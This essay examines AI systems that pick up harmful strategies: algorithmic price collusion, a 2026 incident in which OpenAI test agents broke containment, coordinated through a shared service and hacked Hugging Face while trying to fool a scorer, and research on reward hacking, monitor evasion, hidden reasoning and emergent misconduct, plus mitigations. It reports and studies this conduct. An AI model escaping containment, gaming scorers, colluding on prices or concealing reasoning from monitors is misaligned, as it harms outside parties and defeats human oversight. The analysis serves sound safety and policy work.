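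The experiment's main weakness is that the algorithms learned extremely slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half at one price a minute, or over 2,300 years at one price a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but real markets may not stay the same for long enough. When a third company kept entering and leaving the simulated market, the gain fell below 60%.

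### Language models and real markets

Language models remove much of the delay because they don't have to learn from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a similar simulated market in which language models set prices, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was also a machine. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level in runs of only 300 periods. A later version of the paper reports that the result holds with GPT-5.2.

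The wording of the instructions affected the prices the model set. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

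Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning influenced their prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced a model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. This suggests that concern about price wars helps keep prices up, though the passage may not fully explain why the model chose its original price.

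Other simulations have had similar results. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes one by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann in which two sellers run by language models also kept prices above the competitive level. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found collusion among language models in small auctions, but competition returned as the number of bidders rose. The danger therefore seems greatest in markets with few competitors.

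Evidence from real markets is thinner because companies rarely disclose what software they use. In the best-known study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in pricing patterns to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing algorithms. In areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. According to Fish and colleagues, a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and others found that markups grew faster at companies that had adopted AI pricing. That is weaker evidence of collusion, because a company can also raise its markup by learning which customers will pay more.

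### When nobody made an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the EU forbids companies to fix prices together, but a claimant usually needs evidence of an agreement or some other contact between them. A company that watches its rivals' prices and responds to them independently acts lawfully. If prices stay high anyway, economists call the result tacit collusion.

The law permits tacit collusion for a sensible reason. If two petrol stations face each other across a road, each owner can see that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so neither cuts prices. A court could hardly order them to ignore each other's prices. People are also fairly bad at tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments in which it was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some newer studies found more of it. If algorithms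 can collude tacitly even with four sellers, the law may be permitting something that was harmless mainly because people found it difficult.

Foreseeability doesn't solve the problem here. A retailer that has read these experiments can foresee that its pricing agent may learn to keep prices high, and this would count against it in a negligence case. But keeping prices high isn't unlawful in itself, so what the retailer could foresee may not be a legal wrong. AB 316 doesn't solve the problem either, because it stops the retailer from blaming the software, but a customer who alleges price-fixing still has to show an agreement.

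Recent statutes mostly deal with companies that share pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt its recommended prices. The definition covers a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. New York has barred landlords since December 2025 from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates between several owners.

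These laws suit a case in which many landlords send their data to one company and follow its advice. They do much less about two retailers that each train their own algorithm on public prices. The retailers share no software and have made no agreement, so the situation that Calvano and colleagues simulated would probably still be lawful.

A bolder option is to forbid certain pricing rules, whether or not there was an agreement. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues called for a policy change and for computer scientists, economists and legal scholars to work out the details together. Algorithms are easier to test than managers because a regulator could put them in a simulated market, force a price cut and see how they respond.

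A regulator would find it difficult to decide which responses to forbid. Honest competitors also match each other's price cuts, and a badly written rule could punish companies for lowering their prices. The regulator would have to look at the whole pattern, especially whether prices returned to a high level afterwards. With language models, it might also have to repeat the test whenever a company changed a sentence in the model's instructions. And if companies kept only the algorithms that passed, those algorithms might behave competitively only in the test, just as Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently when they were tested.

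### Paying without being at fault

The main advantage of liability without fault is that victims can get compensation without having to identify a careless engineer. This matters a lot when hundreds of people worked on a system and none of them chose the strategy that caused the injury. A company that profits from the system and can insure itself pays for the harm, instead of the victim.

Strict liability can also deter harm that negligence law does not. Suppose a company earns $50,000 a year from a delivery robot that causes an average of $80,000 in injuries, even with every precaution a court would consider reasonable. Under negligence, the company pays nothing and keeps the robot running. If it has to pay for all the injuries, it loses $30,000 a year and will probably withdraw the robot. If another $10,000 of testing would reduce the injuries to $20,000, the company could run the tests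 and make $20,000, even if no court would have thought to require them. This incentive is particularly useful for selected behaviour, because the developer is more likely than a judge to know which tests are worth running.

The incentive works only if victims can connect the harm to the product and the company has enough money to pay. A company that expects most victims never to make that connection has less reason to be careful. The incentive is also limited to the kinds of damage the law covers. The new EU directive, for example, does not cover a stranger's loss from a cancelled booking.

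Where liability doesn't depend on fault, having to pay damages doesn't show that anyone deserved blame. If a robot dog breaks a child's arm, a company that tested it for years could owe the same amount as one that never tested it. The child's parents might receive the money without learning which kind of company they had dealt with, because the court has little reason to look for fault it doesn't need to find.

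## Who was answerable for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Where the law doesn't require fault, the public may never learn who decided what. But much of that information is public for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, without being told to. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe the attack in detail.

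### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

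Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't allow an attack. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. All the environments installed software through the same internal service, and on 8 July agents found that they could use it to leave each other messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

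From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into software run by a customer of another company, Modal, and used it as a base. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. On 20 July, a day after a security alert, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

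### What they were after

The attack first looked like an attempt to steal the answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. METR's later findings suggest that many agents knew they were cheating, and that most had a main motive other than stealing the answers.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, so they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped Hugging Face had clues.

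METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. About 60 joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had found the flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they had already calculated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did nothing to improve their scores. An engineer who examined the scoring code for loopholes would have found that it accepted calculated flags, but would not have found a reason to attack another company. To anticipate the attack, the engineer would also have had to consider what the agents might wrongly expect the scorer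 to do.

### Selected behaviour or a reasoned choice?

Many agents recorded that the attack was outside the scope of their task and went on anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused, writing that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but a third agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen passwords. An agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner asked the others for permission, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulation. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

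The behaviour looks like it came from reasoning within a single run, since agents with the same training made different decisions and their written reasons often matched what they did. The test can't have selected the behaviour, because an evaluation measures a model without changing it.

But training may have selected something close to it. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded agents for breaking rules. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward too. During one training run, agents became more likely to probe systems they weren't supposed to touch. Serious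 cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply.

Training and the agents' own reasoning therefore probably both contributed. Training seems to have made agents more likely to go around a restriction when they were stuck, while their reasoning in each run determined whether they did so and how far they went. The attack also spread by imitation. When one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, it told the others, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Techniques that seemed to work became more common on the message board without any developer scoring them, a little like the spread of traits in an ecosystem scenario.

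The behaviour's rising rate during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, since the model was also becoming more capable. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training without the rewards for break-ins and giving both versions the same impossible tasks. If the new version rarely attacked anyone, selection would be the better explanation. To test the role of reasoning, researchers could rewind a run, remove the remark that other agents were taking part, and see whether the agent continued. Fish and colleagues used a similar method on language models that set prices.

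In early experiments, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software it uses in its products, which made them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. The behaviour therefore depended partly on the agents' circumstances, but this doesn't rule out selection as its cause. Selection also led Ofria's digital organisms to behave differently in different surroundings.

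Outsiders can't run the decisive experiments because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the research model. METR's investigation also didn't cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had called in July for investigations of this question, preferably by independent researchers.

### The decisions behind the attack

Whether training or circumstances mattered more affects which people have the most to explain. People made at least six decisions that contributed to the attack:

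| Decision | What people at OpenAI knew or could have known |
|---|---|
| Train a model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and reward it for completed tasks | Models often exploit flawed scoring |
| Test it on 898 tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible |
| Turn off the filters that block dangerous hacking | The agents would attempt attacks, since that was the purpose of the test |
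| Let separate environments share a service that could reach the internet | In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission |
| Let the test continue after a security alert on 27 June | Staff had traced the alert to agents that were using the service to communicate and to move through the network |
| Restart testing on 7 July | Agents had taken over the shared service as administrators |

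Some of these decisions are easy to defend. With the filters on, the test would have measured the filters as well as the model, and OpenAI needed to know what the model could do. But turning off one protection makes the others more important, and the main remaining protection was the separation between the agents and everyone else.

The training decision is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's engineers knew about this kind of failure and had a tool that could have detected it. OpenAI says, plausibly, that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended, and nobody could expect its engineers to check every task by hand. But OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of its models, mainly when staff used them for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and tests, and says the current version would have alerted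 its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

It would be unfair to put most of the blame on whoever was on call on 27 June. They had enough information to be worried, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. But OpenAI is only now writing clear rules about which behaviour staff must report and who can stop a test. Without those rules, an employee who halted an expensive experiment might have had to justify doing so alone. Blaming the person on call would repeat the mistake people made with the safety driver in the Uber crash.

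The strongest case for blaming OpenAI is that it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after its security staff found that somebody had taken over the shared service. The staff had taken the service offline and, over the next day, rebuilt it, removed a shared password and blocked the known route to administrator access. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI could reasonably have expected agents to try to break out again, because it had just watched agents do so through the same service. This time they used a different flaw, which nobody at the company knew about. That would be a good excuse if blame required foreseeing the specific flaw, but cutting the service off from the internet would have stopped the agents from using any flaw in it to get online. OpenAI also had control, since it could have waited.

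The leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July hadn't grasped that agents were communicating with each other, even though an internal team had seen this in May and the staff who answered the alert in June had seen it again. The managers who could have arranged for warnings to reach the right people bear most of the responsibility for this failure.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goal. The combination may have been unexpected, but the individual parts were not. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and had never seen a model solve 198 of the tasks, and its staff had known about the messages for weeks. The combination wasn't obviously rare either. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during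 testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Other people also contributed. The shared service and Hugging Face's software both had undiscovered flaws, and some Hugging Face users had left their passwords exposed online. These people may owe their own customers or colleagues an explanation. But most complex software has undiscovered flaws, and only OpenAI could have known that it was running thousands of agents trained to look for them.

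### Should OpenAI have run the test this way?

In 2016 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed 16 conditions for the responsible use of technology whose risks nobody yet has enough experience to judge. He treats introducing such technology as an experiment on society, so many of his conditions resemble the rules for medical research. Four of the conditions are especially relevant here.

One is to contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. OpenAI tried, but too much of the containment depended on a single service. It now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests and forbids any route to the internet except a controlled service that supplies stored web pages for particular tasks. If these measures were practical in August, at least some were probably practical in June, although they might have delayed the research.

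Another condition is to increase the scale gradually. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. With 50 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%, but with 10,000 it is practically certain. The message board increased the risk because it soon made one agent's discovery available to all the others. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer. A few dozen agents with short time limits would have revealed less about the model's full abilities, but staff could have read what they did before launching thousands more.

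Van de Poel also wants the people exposed to an experiment to know about it and have some influence over it. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal's customer knew about the test or had any say in it. OpenAI presumably didn't ask them because it expected the agents to stay contained, which would have left no outsider exposed. That is reasonable only while the containment is reliable, and by 7 July OpenAI had good reason to doubt it. It could at least have warned the companies whose websites its agents had tried to use. In May, during training, agents had already used exposed passwords to create content on Hugging Face, though OpenAI may not have discovered this until its later investigation.

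The last of the four is that any harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, victims should receive compensation. Hugging Face can replace passwords and rebuild servers, but nobody can undo the copying of private code. Agents also put some private data into public datasets, where other people may have downloaded it.

These conditions count strongly against restarting a test of this size two days after finding that agents had taken over the service that was supposed to help contain them. They don't show that OpenAI should never have tested the model. A company that doesn't know whether its model can hack other systems can't protect anyone from it, and testing only after release would be worse.

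### Who has answered so far

If answerability means explaining oneself to the people affected, OpenAI has partly answered for the attack. It admitted its role a day after discovering it, and its technical report includes embarrassing details that outsiders would have struggled to uncover. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and delayed other large training runs.

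But the independent investigation covered only seven questions, which METR and OpenAI had agreed on and most of which were similar to ones METR had already proposed. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They could study what the agents did and wrote, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well its staff had responded. The public's main account of the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

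METR discloses other limits. It took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, which also had the right to remove confidential information. METR says that no removal hid anything important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the agents' transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

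Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That is a good reason not to treat OpenAI like a criminal gang, but it leaves open whether OpenAI was careless.

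Public authorities can demand answers that a company wouldn't volunteer. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI. These inquiries could establish what METR couldn't, such as who approved the restart and what they had been told.

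OpenAI's own remedies have already had a setback. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's new internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run, responding sooner than it had in June, and then paused other work in which its most capable models use software tools.

### Too capable or badly trained?

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". It believes AI agents are now powerful, persistent and cooperative enough to break through technical controls unless safeguards improve, and that other companies' models will soon be able to do the same. OpenAI is probably right, but this account makes the incident sound like a result of AI progress in general and gives less prominence to one company's decisions.

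An essay in Social Europe argues instead that the models are badly trained rather than too advanced, like a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. It attributes the poor training to the race for general intelligence, imperfect measures of success and hasty decisions about safety. It recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that each do one clearly defined job.

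The rewards for break-ins during training support the essay's diagnosis, but its remedy fits this case less well. ExploitGym was already a narrow task with a simple measure of success, whether the agent had the right flag. That measure was so easy to game that the agents could have passed without leaving OpenAI's network. A model that did nothing but hacking might have been just as willing to attack Hugging Face, because the restraint it lacked had little to do with hacking skill.

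The essay is more convincing about haste. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July, and a less capable model would have given them more time to act on those signs. But the model's abilities did not force OpenAI to resume testing before the people in charge understood what the signs meant.

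## How can designers limit what is selected?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mostly improved its containment and monitoring, which limit what a system can do with a bad strategy. Designers can also make a search less likely to select a bad strategy by changing the objective, searching less hard for a high score, or changing the training tasks and their instructions.

### Penalties and hard constraints

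A penalty fails when a violation adds more points than the penalty subtracts, as in the AlphaEvolve example. A larger penalty works if the designer knows how many points a violation could add. If no program can score below 0 or above 100, even by cheating, a penalty of 101 has the same effect as a ban. But no fixed penalty can outweigh a gain that has no limit, as when o3 tampered with a timer and its code seemed almost infinitely fast.

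A hard constraint removes any candidate that breaks it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used one in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study where AI agents searched for training methods that make small language models safer. After each attempt, a separate program tested the trained model's general knowledge, maths and ability to follow instructions. If the model had become clearly worse at any of these, the program disqualified the method, however much safer the model had become.

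The program counted a trained model as "clearly worse", and disqualified the method, only if the 95% confidence interval for the model's result lay entirely below the original model's. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model answers 80% of them correctly. Each interval extends nearly four percentage points either way, so the trained model could score about seven points lower and still pass. A search that makes enough attempts may well find methods that lower the score by nearly that much without being disqualified.

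Chen and colleagues also made the safety score harder to game. Each method had to improve results on several safety tests at once, and its score was the geometric mean of the improvements (for three tests, the cube root of their product). Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none of it on the third, while another closes half the gap on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% against 50%, but its geometric mean is zero, so the second method scores higher with 50%.

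A constraint's main weakness is that someone has to name what it excludes. A company that forbids its robot to push dirt under rugs may later find the dirt under a sofa. Limiting what a system can reach or physically do, instead of listing forbidden tricks, often helps. A speed limit, for example, would have covered every gait the robot dog might learn. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden test data where the operating system blocked the agents' access, so they didn't have to rely on the agents obeying a rule.

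An instruction is much weaker than a barrier of this kind. In four of Anthropic's hacking evaluations, the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Designers also need to check that a constraint is followed, and a search can find ways around the check. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI monitor read the code for each method before it ran and rejected any method that used data from the tests. The researchers still detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Chen and colleagues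 excluded these runs, but they could not exclude any cheating they had missed.

### Picking a good option instead of the best one

When unethical strategies have an advantage, a wider search is more likely to pick one, so designers can also reduce the risk by searching less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise method for this called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, gives the example of a system that is instructed to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nobody specified that crashes matter.

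A quantilizer starts from ordinary options, such as things people normally do in the same situation. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.1, it could draw 1,000 ordinary options and pick one of the best 100 at random.

This limits the harm even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Let D(a) be the chance of option a in ordinary behaviour. The options that the quantilizer keeps have a total chance of q, so it has to divide each of their chances by q to make them add up to 1. The chance that it picks option a is therefore:

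Q(a) = D(a) / q if it keeps a, and 0 if it doesn't

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm that option a does, and no option does less than zero harm, then:

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

The sum on the right is the average harm of ordinary behaviour, so a quantilizer can multiply that average by at most 1/q. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful options are among the high scorers. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

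Suppose one ordinary strategy in a hundred is unethical. With q = 0.1, the chance of picking an unethical one can't exceed 10%, whatever the returns look like. With the returns from the earlier example, where unethical strategies average half a standard deviation more than ethical ones, the chance is much lower. A strategy needs a score of about 1.29 to reach the top 10%. About 21.5% of the unethical strategies manage this, compared with just under 10% of the ethical ones, so the unethical share of the top tenth is:

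0.01 × 0.215 / 0.1 ≈ 2.2%

The same calculation for other values of q shows what the designer gives up:

| How the system chooses | Highest possible chance of an unethical choice | Chance with these returns | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| From the top half | 2% | 1.4% | 0.8 |
| From the top 10% | 10% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| From the top 1% | 100% | 3.3% | 2.7 |
| The best of a million | 100% | 9.3% | 4.9 |

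Choosing from the top 10% lowers the score by about 3.1 points and makes an unethical choice about 7 percentage points less likely. This is worthwhile only if an unethical strategy does harm equal to more than about 44 points. A discriminatory price might not harm the insurer's accounts that much, but a market crash could do far more harm. The designer usually knows neither the harm nor the shape of the returns, but the cap of 10% holds regardless.

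Few developers limit their searches this way, probably because doing so lowers performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that uniformly weaker optimisation would lower performance significantly and probably wouldn't improve safety enough to justify the loss.

### Where the cap stops helping

The less safe the ordinary behaviour is, the higher the cap. *Embedded Agency* asks where designers would get a set of options they can trust, and this is a serious difficulty for AI agents. On one set of tasks, o3 hacked its reward in about 30% of runs. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 drew its options from those runs, the cap on its rate of reward hacking would be ten times as high, or about 300%, which rules out nothing.

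The cap also applies to each choice separately, so the added risk can compound over several choices. Suppose an accident happens only if a system makes the same mistake three times in a row, and ordinary behaviour includes that mistake 1% of the time. The ordinary chance of an accident is one in a million. With q = 0.1, each mistake could become ten times as likely, so the chance of an accident could rise to one in a thousand.

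Another assumption was that no option does less than zero harm, but an option can also do good that the score leaves out. Ordinary cleaners may notice a leaking pipe while they work, and a system that copies only the fastest tenth of them could lose that benefit. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee when what the score omits can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If it can also do unlimited good, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

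Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately misleading scores. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel as far as possible without falling. In all three games, systems that maximised the score exploited its flaws, and quantilizers did better on the real aim. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The programs could only approximate a true quantilizer, which may explain some of these results.

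### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers of language models more often use a looser relative of the quantilizer. They start from a model they trust to some extent and subtract points as training moves it away:

objective = reward − β × drift

Drift here is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. β sets the size of the penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a drift of ln 10, or about 2.3.

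A limit on average drift is weaker than a limit on each option. Suppose training raises the chance of one dangerous action from one in a million to one in ten, and slightly lowers the chance of every other action. The drift is only about 1.1, less than half the quantilizer's, although the dangerous action has become 100,000 times as likely. The drift term is also a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Carey makes a similar point about methods that add a score for imitating people to a score for the task, and shows that the losses from these methods can be unlimited.

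A mild penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four openly available models on coding tasks with known flaws, setting the penalty's weight, β, to three values from 0 to 0.02. All four models learned to hack their reward at most of these values. A much larger β would presumably prevent this, but it would also prevent the models from learning much else.

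### Rewards that look one step ahead

Some reward hacks need preparation. A system may have to disable a camera before it can cheat unseen, for example, and ordinary reinforcement learning can teach both steps, because the reward for cheating also makes the preparation more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove this incentive. Ordinary training maximises the reward for the present step plus all later ones:

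r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In their method, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

r₁ + approval

An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each step looks for the future without seeing its outcome. A system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a program and then write code that passed them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose easy tests and thorough tests each earn 1 point for being correct, but the code later earns another 1 point on the easy tests and only 0.4 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training then favours easy tests, by 2 points to 1.4. If an overseer gives 0.2 points of approval to easy tests and 0.8 to thorough ones, and the code's later points no longer count, training favours thorough tests, by 1.8 points to 1.2.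 The actual results were similar. The model trained normally learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. The model trained with approval earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code, according to separate tests.

In another experiment, a model decided on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to record nationality in code, which shows that penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a system to conceal it. Training with approval avoided this too, because the model was no longer rewarded for passing itself a secret message.

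The method can't stop a one-step hack, such as flattering a user for a high rating. It also failed when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, because this brought the later rewards back in. It doesn't remove bad habits that a model picked up elsewhere.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, because they thought those systems posed limited danger and the method could noticeably reduce performance. That view was reasonable then, but it is harder to defend for agents that can attack another company's servers over several days. However, the tests of the method used short tasks and simple simulated worlds.

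### Repairing the training tasks

Removing an opportunity to cheat is usually better than discouraging a system from taking it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on an AI system trained with reinforcement learning, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another left the correct repair in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up. Some tasks had no instructions, and 982 tasks in one collection lacked the programs they needed. Impossible tasks are especially harmful because only an attempt that cheats can earn a reward.

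Checking this many tasks by hand would take a long time, so developers have begun to automate the checking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that looked for ways to cheat on the training tasks. The developers repeatedly ran the agent and fixed what it found, until it could no longer cheat on any of the tasks.

That result shows only that one agent could find no more exploits. A more capable model may find others, and models usually become more capable during training. Avalon-M1's developers audited their tasks beforehand but found that training was the real test, so they kept checking throughout. Anthropic also reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

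Designers can add training tasks that teach good conduct, as well as repair existing tasks. When Anthropic investigated its four incidents, it found that models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, such as deciding that a real company's computers were part of a simulation. Adding tasks meant to teach good conduct reduced this tendency on a separate test. In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. That rate is still alarming, and Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the added tasks.

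### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on coding tests may affect a model's behaviour in other situations. Golechha and colleagues, who later tried to reproduce the study, describe its design. The researchers taught a model about several ways to cheat, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that discussed them. One trick was to end the test program before any test could fail. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these tricks earned a reward, including tasks from Anthropic's real training. Finally, they tested its behaviour in situations unrelated to coding tests.

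Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developer's aims to avoid further training. Nobody had rewarded any of this. The cleaning robot's slow braking spread in a similar way, because it came with a successful trick. Here, though, the connection probably came from human writing, from which the model may have learned that people who cheat in one way often misbehave in others.

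The most reliable remedy in the study was, surprisingly, to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), one of two papers that introduced the method, explains that developers add a request for the bad behaviour to each training task and leave it out when people use the model. If the instructions already account for the cheating, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without them.

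*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. Jose and Stastny trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and by the end of training it cheated nearly every time. They then combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. One measure was whether the model, when put in charge of trading at a firm, would frame a colleague to gain more influence. The five models that had learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models trained on tasks with the flaws removed. Models that had learned to cheat with inoculation scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat.

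Golechha and colleagues found both effects to be weaker. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to other misconduct. Among the models that learned about the tricks from invented documents, overall misconduct ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and in one run the model framed its colleague 65% of the time. Misconduct hardly rose in the largest model they trained with the tricks in its instructions. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit, although they tested it only on a small model. The disagreement could come from differences in the models, the training or how each team judged misconduct, and nobody has yet separated these possible causes.

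Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. When Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective. They suggest trying several instructions on the untrained model and using the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In the four cases where they could measure it, the correlation between how much bad behaviour an instruction produced in the untrained model and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

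Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. When they questioned the model, it answered as if reward hacking were acceptable, even under pressure. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the models that had not been inoculated. A developer therefore can't check whether such training has worked by questioning the model.

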